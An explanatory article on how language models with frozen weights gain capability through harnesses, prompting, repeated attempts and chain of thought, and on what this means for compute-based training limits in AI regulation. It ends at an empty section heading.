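# Capability gains with frozen weights, and what they mean for defining AI training

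## What frozen weights are and what can change around them

A large language model is a program that turns text into more text by doing arithmetic with a very large collection of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and engineers call them frozen if the developer then leaves them unchanged while people use the model. A model with frozen weights can still get much better at a task, because the result also depends on what text goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out, and people can improve both. Better prompts, search tools, saved notes and repeated attempts all work this way. Engineers like these gains because they cost little. They are awkward for lawmakers because several existing and proposed rules on advanced AI are based on how much computing a developer used for training.

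### How training sets the weights

Text enters a model as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. In the forward pass, the model multiplies and adds these inputs through many layers of weights, then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training text already contains the right next token, so the training program can compute a loss, which is close to zero if the model gave that token a high probability and grows as that probability falls. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the program shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and starts again with new text.

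A toy model with a single weight, w, shows how training changes weights. Its output is w times its input, and w starts at 2, so an input of 3 gives 6. If the right answer is 9, the squared error is 9, and its gradient with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, so the error falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2.18, the output becomes 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05. Real training does this to billions of weights at once, over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored outputs) change the weights by the same kind of step. Developers call them post-training when they follow the first long run on general text.

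Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses only the forward pass. The program picks a next token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It computes no loss and leaves the weights unchanged. The text does change the temporary values passed between layers, which is why a good prompt can improve the output.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that each request OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, makes to the model is stateless. The request doesn't rely on anything the server kept from the previous one, so the program sends the whole conversation again every time. This can surprise people who have used a chatbot that seems to remember them.

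### The harness

The program around the model is its harness, or scaffold. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* compares the model to an engine and describes the harness as the software that manages context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division, writing the agent as a pair (M, H), where M is the fixed model and H is everything other than the weights that governs how the model handles a task. A harness's score is the average result of running M inside it on a set of tasks. If M stays the same and H changes, any reliable difference in the score comes from H.

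M is the base model, whatever training it has already had. It can be a reasoning model, which developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. The weights encode this behavior, so it belongs to M, even though a prompt can produce something similar without changing the weights.

Most of H reaches the model as text. The prompt holds the instructions and can also hold worked examples, which are a few questions with answers that set a pattern for the next answer. A search program can add text, such as pages from a manual that wasn't in the training data, and the harness can load notes from an earlier task from a file. Tools also work through text. The prompt lists the available commands, the model outputs a request for one, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt. All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens for one call.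 Bolin points out that this limit covers the output as well as the input. When a long job is about to exceed it, Codex replaces the history with a shorter representation of it.

The number of attempts and the control code affect results without being part of the text the model reads. Control code determines when to call the model and what to do with each answer. For instance, it might collect five answers to one question and keep the most common. Each extra call adds to the computing done when the model is used, known as test-time compute, but not to the computing done in training.

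### One bug, with and without a harness

Suppose an online shop shows its European customers delivery dates with the day and month swapped, and a programmer asks a bare model for a fix in one sentence. With only that sentence to go on, the model will probably give a decent general explanation of date formats and some sample code with guessed file and function names. If the programmer pastes in the faulty function, the output improves, which is already a gain from changing the prompt. But the model can't run the new code, so the programmer has to do the harness's job by hand, copying the code into the project, running the tests and typing in any errors.

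A harness of the kind Bolin describes sends the model the programmer's request along with general instructions, a list of tools (including one for running commands on the programmer's machine), rules on which files the agent may change, and the name of the current folder. The model first outputs a request to search the project for code that handles dates. The harness runs the search, appends the results to the text and calls the model again. The model next outputs a request to read a file, then one to run the existing tests, which all pass because none of them uses a European date. The model writes a test that does, and it fails as expected. An edit makes the new test pass but breaks an older test for invoices, because the invoice code relied on the swapped order. The model makes another edit and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The loop ends when the model outputs an ordinary message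 instead of a tool request.

That comes to about ten calls, all with the same weights. By the last call the text contained the right file, a failing test and an error message from the invoice code, none of which the bare model had. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a bug in a login module, with the same division of labour. The model does the reasoning at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, handles permissions and decides when to stop. Ten calls is a modest number, since an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, according to Bolin.

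### Counting training compute

The usual measure of training is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives the total for a standard language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains where the six comes from. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, two operations in total. The backward pass takes about twice as many, adding four, because it computes gradients for the weights and for each layer's inputs, which are used to pass the error back to earlier layers. Inference has no backward pass, so it uses only two operations per parameter per token, as JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*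 notes.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate, as an example, the training compute of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens as 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Running that model takes about 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, so training it took as much compute as running it for roughly ten trillion tokens.

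The rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones and needs more computation as the text gets longer. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention increases the rule's estimate by a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). Their contexts were 1,024 tokens long, so they could ignore this increase. For a model 8,000 numbers wide processing 100,000 tokens of agent history, the fraction is about one, so the rule misses about half the computation.

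Laws and draft agreements set their limits in this unit. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A new prompt or tool doesn't obviously fit that list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give figures, and the limits above which they would forbid training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which adds a separate limit of 10²³ for post-training. The training compute of the Commission's example model is a thirteenth of the 10²⁴ limit.

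### Counting attempts

Repeated attempts are the easiest part of a harness to measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a model with 12 billion parameters, on 164 short Python problems. (OpenAI has since reused the name for its coding agent.) They wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones, and they gave each problem a set of unit tests, small checks that the code returns the right results. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests, so pass@1 is the share solved in a single attempt.

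Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, 200 in their case, counted the c correct ones, and worked out how often a random selection of k from those n would include a success. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) of those selections contain only failures. For each problem, then,

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

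and the average over all problems is the score. Take a problem with 10 attempts, of which 2 are correct, and let k be 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 possible selections, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them miss both correct attempts. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ instead, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, and the bias runs downward: over many repetitions it comes out too low on average.

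Their model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100 attempts, using the same weights. Further fine-tuning on correct examples of similar functions raised the single-attempt score only to 37.7%. Current models solve nearly all of these problems on the first try, so the percentages are out of date, but the measure is still used.

The extra attempts also took far less compute than training. By the rule of six, fine-tuning the original model on 100 billion tokens took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. If an attempt runs to 100 tokens (an assumption, but these are short functions), 100 attempts at each of the 164 problems take about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, around 180,000 times less. A user has to spend that compute again for every new batch of problems.

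Most of the gain depends on having the unit tests. Chen and colleagues also tried submitting only the attempt, out of 100, whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. This raised the more heavily fine-tuned version's score from 37.7% to 44.5%, compared with 77.5% when the tests were used to choose the attempt. Having a correct attempt among the hundred is much less useful when nobody can easily check the answers.

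Pass@k also captures successes that a single attempt would nearly always miss. For one sample problem in the paper, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts passes is about 39%. If the chance per attempt is zero, it stays at zero over any number of attempts. A rise in pass@1 can therefore mean that a model now reliably solves a problem it used to solve once in 200 tries, rather than one it could never solve before.

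### The question for rules on training

A limit on training compute is a safeguard only to the extent that training compute tracks what the finished system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Post-training changes the weights, but extra compute at the time of use does not, and some rules count only processes that change weights. For most general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines count the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", though they ask for a wider total for models with systemic risk. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty leaves out methods such as prompting. Under such rules, a developer could stay below every training limit, put the frozen model into a better harness, and perhaps get a system as capable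 as one the limit was meant to prevent. The seriousness of this gap depends on how large the gains are on tasks the harness wasn't tuned for, and on how much more training would have produced the same gains, a factor researchers call the compute-equivalent gain.

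## A 2023 survey that converted gains into training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to improve a model after its first long training run. Their inventors had tested them on different benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and it's hard to say whether ten more points in maths is a bigger improvement than ten more in general knowledge. To compare the techniques, Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain, an estimate of how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount. A summary from the research organisation Epoch AI put the gains at "5 to 20x more compute at less than 1% the cost". Most of the techniques change weights, so that range is only partly about frozen models.

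### How the conversion works

The definition has four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that it would take to train a model that reaches p* without the technique.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique improves the score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would. All the training runs should be compute-optimal, meaning that no other balance of model size and data would reach the same score with less compute.

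Davidson and colleagues used scores from published papers and ran no new experiments. The papers rarely covered enough models to find C′ exactly, so the researchers often settled for a lower bound. To get one, they looked for a small model that, with the technique, beat a larger model of the same family without it.

Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples into the prompt, shows how this works. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of six, each model's training compute is proportional to its parameter count. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them. The larger model took 26 times as much compute to train, and matching the smaller model's score without examples would have taken even more, so the gain is above 26. On two other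 benchmarks, the largest model it beat this way had 13 billion parameters, which makes the gain about 2.

Where the papers contained no such upset, Davidson and colleagues sometimes assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. They did this for a verifier, a model that developers train to rate candidate answers so that a program can submit the best one. Training the verifier on human checks of every reasoning step, instead of on whether the final answer was right, added about 8 points on a maths benchmark. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute scored 72% there against 52%, a difference of 20 points. If 20 points cost a factor of 200, then 8 points cost

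200^(8/20) ≈ 8

so the better verifier was worth about eight times the compute.

### Which techniques leave the weights alone

The survey's main table has estimates in fourteen of its sixteen rows. The table below reproduces them, sorted by whether the technique changes any weights. The last two columns give the compute used for fine-tuning, as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to run the model, as a multiple of what it was before.

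| Technique | Weights | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | frozen | above 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on some others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought | frozen | above 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 |
| LATS agent | frozen | above 10 on coding problems | none | about 80 |
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | changed | above 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
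| WebGPT (web browser) | changed | above 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| RETRO (text retrieval) | changed | above 43 on one dataset, lower on others | under 3.3% | under 1.1 |
| Verifier rating 100 answers | changed | above 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200 |
| Verifier trained on each step | changed | about 8 on maths | 0.001% | 1 |
| AlphaCode's choice of samples | changed | about 6 on coding | 0.45% | under 2 |
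| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text | changed | about 5 on science, above 67 on maths | 10% | 1 |
| The same, plus a majority vote | changed | above 6 on science, above 2,000 on maths | 10% | above 16 or 64 |
| Imitating a larger model | changed | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning on self-written puzzles | changed | above 22 on coding | 0.04% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training on human demonstrations and ratings) | changed | above 3,900 on following instructions, none on many benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

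Only three of the fourteen techniques leave the weights frozen. Their headline figures are 9, 10 and 26, so the range of 5 to 20 times still seems to hold for them. The "less than 1%" figure refers to fine-tuning, which they don't need, so it means little for them. Instead, they multiply the compute needed to run the model by between 5 and 80. With nine of the eleven techniques that change the weights, running the model takes less than twice as much compute as before.

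The division between the two groups has also changed since 2023. Toolformer and WebGPT needed fine-tuning because the models of the time hadn't learned to use tools. A current agent like Codex can use a new tool described in its prompt because earlier training taught the model how to request tools.

All three frozen-weight figures look weaker on closer inspection. The figure for few-shot prompting drops from 26 to 2 on a different benchmark. The figure for chain of thought, in which a prompt leads the model to write out its reasoning, comes from Google's PaLM models. On two sets of maths problems, the prompt helped the 62-billion-parameter model more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a figure of about 9 (540/62). But Google trained all the PaLM models on the same 780 billion tokens, or about 97 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters,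 and 1.4 for the largest. The largest model was badly undertrained, so it scored lower than it could have with the same compute and was easier to match.

Davidson and colleagues checked this with a second set of models, which they thought were less undertrained. On seven of eight datasets, the gain from chain of thought was between 1.2 and 2. The eighth gave 0.05, which is meaningless because the larger model scored worse than the smaller one on that dataset. These datasets contained less maths, where chain of thought tends to help most, so undertraining probably accounts for only part of the drop.

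LATS is a program that has a language model try several actions, tests the results, and uses the model's comments on its failures to choose what to try next. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems from Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary few-shot prompt. OpenAI hadn't published the training compute of either model, so the factor of 10 between them comes from outside estimates of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

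The GPT-4 score is uncertain too. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, found four papers that had measured GPT-4 on HumanEval without a harness, and their results were 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, just below the highest of these, so the lower bound of 10 narrowly fails if that result is used. Lifland and colleagues also put the running cost at about 168 times, not 80, after checking with the developers of LATS.

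The survey describes one more frozen-weight gain, which its table omits. AlphaCode, a system from DeepMind, writes many candidate programs for a problem, discards those that fail the example tests and submits ten of the rest. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times the training compute, so writing a thousand times as many candidates more than made up for a 100-fold difference in training compute. This is the largest frozen-weight gain that the survey supports with a direct comparison. Like the gain in Chen and colleagues' experiment, it depends on having tests.

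A rule that counts every parameter change as training would formally cover the other eleven techniques, but they might still fall below a compute limit. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times less than the 10²³ FLOP limit on post-training in the draft agreement on artificial superintelligence.

### Where the measure breaks down

The largest values in the survey come from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers with their mathematical notation kept intact. On MATH, a benchmark of hard maths problems, the straight-line method gives a gain of 1,700 for the fine-tuning alone and 1,200,000 when the program also collects many answers and submits the most common one. On GSM8K, an easier maths benchmark, the corresponding gains are 5 and 6. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

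The formula can easily produce huge values. Suppose a technique adds 6 points to a benchmark score. If ten times the training compute adds 10 points, the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(6/10), or about 4. If ten times the compute adds only 1 point, the gain is 10⁶, even though the technique improved the score by the same amount. A huge compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that extra training compute does little to improve performance on the task.

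Selective reporting may bias the estimates in the same direction. People who invent a technique choose which benchmarks to report, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that they are more likely to include a larger model for comparison when it makes the technique look good. The two models being compared may also come from different families, as in the estimates for Toolformer and for imitating a larger model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) applies the same measure to training methods and has a related problem, since it can't separate the effect of a method from differences in training data.

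The gain can also depend on the size of the model. The extra compute a plain model needs to catch up then differs from the compute an enhanced model saves, and Davidson and colleagues note that either could reasonably define the gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single number with a function of training compute, f(C). Its experiments concern methods for the main training run, but they show how much scale can matter. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, switching from an older network design to the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduces the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought also tended to help larger models more, so a figure from one size of model may be wrong for another.

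For agents, the measure often has no meaning. In the previous section's example of the programmer's date bug, there is no C′ because a bare model can't run the tests, no matter how much compute went into training it. Lifland and colleagues make the same point about tasks that require acting on the internet, where a future GPT-6 without internet access would struggle to beat GPT-4 with it. The survey describes an agent that plays Minecraft and another that runs chemistry experiments but gives no figure for either. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know what a harness adds today, because much of what a harness does is make such tasks possible. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent programs instead, which measures the improvement from one harness to the other but leaves the first one's contribution unknown.

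### Adding gains together

Real systems combine techniques. Davidson and colleagues expected the combined gain to be well below the product of the individual gains, though they had few studies of combinations to go on. For the three frozen-weight figures in the table, that product is 26 × 9 × 10, or 2,340.

Under the straight-line assumption, two techniques' compute gains multiply if and only if their point gains add up. They nearly do on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several documents. Lifland and colleagues treated 15 points there as equivalent to ten times the training compute. ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, added 9 points, equivalent to about 4 times the compute. LATS added 39 points, or about 400 times the compute. Together they added 49 points, or about 1,850 times, slightly more than the product of 1,600. This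 surprised Lifland and colleagues, who had thought that LATS mostly replaced ReAct. Gains can't keep multiplying for long, because scores stop at 100%. Two techniques that fix the same mistakes will also add fewer points together than the sum of what each adds alone.

Lifland and colleagues had a practical reason to care about totals. They were working on risk assessment for an organisation called SaferAI and wanted to know how much more capable a stolen or openly released model would become as people found better ways to use it. They started from the survey's figures, added some newer techniques and cut most gains down to a guess at their value on an "average task". To combine techniques of the same kind, they raised the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1 that stood for how well the two go together. Chain of thought, for example, got a gain of 3 and an exponent of 0.5, which turned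 the 26 from few-shot prompting into 26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45. To combine the five kinds, they sorted the subtotals from largest to smallest and used

total = G₀ × G₁^0.6 × G₂^(0.6²) × G₃^(0.6³) × G₄^(0.6⁴)

so that each further kind counts for less. Their subtotals for late 2023 were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for harness programs and 16 for tools. Together these come to about 45,000. Prompting and harness programs alone, which leave the weights frozen, come to about 440 by the same formula.

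Neither total deserves much trust, because the constant of 0.6 and most of the exponents were judgment calls. The total grew about tenfold a year with a constant of 0.6, but fourfold with 0.3 and fortyfold with 0.8. The later techniques also tended to use more compute when the model was run, so some of the growth came from that extra compute. There must also be a limit to the gains, since it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without retraining it. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the trend too seriously, and recommended that future work run experiments and mostly track raw scores instead. Lifland listed the tenfold figure again in May 2025, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, with a warning to take it "very lightly".

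### Estimates since 2023

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) provides the closest thing to an updated figure. It fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then uses the curve to estimate how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the estimate was about 9 times as much. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

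Some of that gain comes from extra training, which changes the weights, and some from letting the finished model write more before it answers. Users can run Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with or without extended thinking on the same weights, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Epoch AI found that they contributed about equally. If the total gain is 10, each contributes a factor of roughly 3, so extended thinking could let a model trained with just under 10²⁴ FLOP match, on these benchmarks, one trained with about 3 × 10²⁴. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer, and it presumably works this well because the training prepared the model for it. The factor of 3 is rough because the curve is based on a handful of models.

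Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, made the reverse conversion, estimating how much more a model has to write to make up for less training. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens, compared with 111,000 for models with the full amount. Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as much, although the two token counts differ only by a factor of 14. The gains shrank as models wrote more, and scores eventually levelled off. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differed in age and training data as well as compute.

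Some studies run the same models in different harnesses, but they report scores and costs instead of training compute. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) followed up the 2023 survey with data on 18 models from a public leaderboard for agents. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness made a model about 100 times cheaper to run at the same accuracy. After adjusting for price and benchmark, they found that the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did.

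*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a conflicting result. In a test of three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the model 2.7%. The two studies probably disagree largely because they compared different kinds of harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared a general-purpose harness with ones that developers had built for a particular benchmark, while all three harnesses in the coding test were general tools that let the model run commands. Even among these general tools, one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

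A proper estimate would need several sizes of one model family, each tested with and without the harness, on tasks that even the bare models can attempt. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, come fairly close to meeting the first part of that requirement. They ran five harnesses on four small models, three of them from the same family, and scored the files each run left behind. Their own harness had the highest average at every size, but they couldn't tell whether the benefit of a better harness grows or shrinks as models get bigger. Without knowing that, nobody can safely apply a gain measured on small models to the large ones that compute limits target.

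## Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large model solves many more maths problems if the solved examples in its prompt show the working as well as the answer. The 2023 survey gives a figure of 9 for this simple change to the prompt.

In one of their examples, the prompt includes a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the answer to this problem gives only the total, 11. The prompt then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27, which is wrong. In the second version of the prompt, the tennis answer explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. With that one change and the same weights, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and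 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Researchers had already trained models to write out their working, but that took a large collection of worked solutions, while chain-of-thought prompting needs only a few. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that users of the original method still had to write new examples for each kind of task. A later version replaced the examples with a general instruction, "Let's think step by step".

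### The 2022 experiments

Wei and colleagues wrote eight solved examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five maths benchmarks. (The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice and got its own four.) The comparison prompt had bare answers in place of the worked ones. They ran both prompts on five families of models, with up to 540 billion parameters, and did no training. These are some of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps:

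| Model | Answers only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |

The 56.9% narrowly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. Current models solve nearly all of these problems, so the scores now matter less than how the effect varied with model size. The largest models roughly tripled their scores, while the smallest got slightly worse.

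Wei and colleagues found that the small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes never reached an answer. Even the 62-billion-parameter PaLM often went wrong. Of 45 errors they read, 20 came from misunderstanding the question and 18 from leaving out a step. One problem was to work out how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter model multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24, while the 540-billion-parameter model first converted the length to 48 inches and got 8.

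Model size may matter so much because errors compound across steps. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 50% per step, it's right about 3% of the time. A model that can't do the individual steps gains little from writing them down, and may do worse than it would by guessing from how the question looks. The size at which written steps start to help varies by task. They raised the smallest PaLM's score from 2.6% to more than 18% on a task that involved joining the last letters of the words in a name.

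Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered, using LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K with bare answers and 14.3% with written steps. Writing only an equation before the answer gave 5.4%. Writing a row of dots, to provide extra computation without any content, gave 6.4%, and putting the steps after the answer gave 6.1%. So the steps helped only when they contained actual working and came before the answer. The wording of the examples mattered less on GSM8K, where examples by other people or in a terser style gave between 11.1% and 17.6%. It mattered more on a task about tracking coin flips, where one person's examples gave 99.6% and another's gave 71.4%, compared with about 50% for bare answers.

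### How much training the prompt was worth

The GSM8K scores show why the survey's figure is a lower bound. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% with written steps, higher than the 17.9% that the 540-billion-parameter model scored without them. The gain must therefore be greater than the ratio of the two models' training compute, about 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues rounded to 9.

How much higher depends heavily on the benchmark. Applying the survey's straight-line method to the scores at these two sizes gives a rough estimate for each of the five maths benchmarks. On GSM8K, 8.7 times the compute added 8.3 points and the written steps added 20.3 points, so the estimated gain is 8.7^(20.3/8.3), or about 200.

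| Benchmark | 62 billion, answers only | 62 billion, with steps | 540 billion, answers only | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6% | 29.9% | 17.9% | 200 |
| MAWPS | 61.8% | 80.3% | 79.2% | 10 |
| ASDiv | 58.7% | 61.9% | 72.1% | 1.7 |
| SVAMP | 48.2% | 46.7% | 69.4% | 0.9 |
| AQuA | 25.6% | 22.4% | 25.2% | no estimate |

A line through two points is weak evidence, and the figure of 200 partly reflects how little PaLM gained on GSM8K from growing without more training data. Still, on maths word problems alone, the gain from the same prompting method on the same model ranged from below 1 to very large. The gain also varied with model size. At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning steps lowered the GSM8K score, so the gain there was below 1. On the letter-joining task, the same small model with steps beat the largest model without them, so the gain there was above 67.

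Davidson and colleagues' second estimate, which was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets, used models from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Davidson and colleagues drew a line through the scores without chain of thought at 52 and 175 billion parameters, then used it to estimate how large a model without chain of thought would have to be to match the 52-billion-parameter model with it. This assumes that both models saw the same amount of training data.

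These lower figures are probably fairer to the comparison models, but they leave out the most important case, AQuA, the eighth dataset, where the method broke down. AQuA was the only dataset made up of maths problems, and written steps helped most there, raising the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 28% to 43%. On the other seven, the steps changed that model's score by less than 5 points in either direction. The highest of the seven estimates, 2, is for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, where the steps lowered the larger model's score from 71% to 66%. Differences between estimates from 1.2 to 2 therefore mean very little. A reasonable reading of both sets is that the prompt was worth a factor of 1 to 2 on general questions and sometimes 10 or more on multi-step arithmetic, provided the model was big enough.

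### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. It can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to wait for a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent calculations the model can do in sequence before it outputs a token. If the answer has to come first, the whole calculation must fit within that limit.

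Writing a token gets around this, because the token goes back in at the bottom layer for the next forward pass. In the cafeteria problem, once "3" is in the text, the model only has to add 6 to it. In a model with 100 layers, the longest chain of dependent calculations behind the first output token is 100 layers long. After the model has written 40 tokens, the chain can be more than 4,000 layers long, because the model has used the same weights many more times in sequence.

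This also explains why the dots didn't help. They give the model more forward passes, but a dot carries no intermediate result, so later passes can't build on earlier ones in the same way. Lanham and colleagues repeated the test on their eight tasks, replacing the written reasoning with dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought, and found no gain in accuracy.

Theorists have worked out what the extra steps make possible. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a list of n instructions each rearranges them. Someone who writes down the order after every instruction can follow a list of any length. A transformer that has to answer immediately can't do this for arbitrarily long lists, however good its weights are, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the range of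 solvable problems grows with the number of written tokens allowed for an input of length n:

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems within reach of a certain kind of circuit with a fixed number of layers (a class called TC⁰) |
| About log n | at most slightly more, and still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About n | everything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups |
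| Any fixed power of n | exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. It assumes an idealised transformer whose numbers get slightly more precise as the text gets longer, and in which each part of the attention gives every earlier token either no weight or an equal share. The proof also needs small changes to how the model usually rescales its internal values and to whether a token can attend to itself. The limits on what transformers can do hold without these changes, though the claim that transformers can't solve some problems again rests on standard conjectures.

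Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with different assumptions in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Their transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores every number with a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. Intuitively, each step records the output of one gate. However, the model's width has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, and each length may need its own weights. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, transformers with no limit on written steps can simulate any Turing machine, while essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

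These theorems prove only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and a prompt may not get a particular frozen model to use such a procedure, so the theorems are compatible with the failure of the small PaLM. Li and colleagues also tested the idea by training transformers on four artificial tasks. On the three that seem to require serial work, including composing rearrangements like those of the cups, models without written steps needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with steps needed only a few layers. But they trained separate models for the two conditions, so the gain came from training and prompting together.

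### Which tasks benefit

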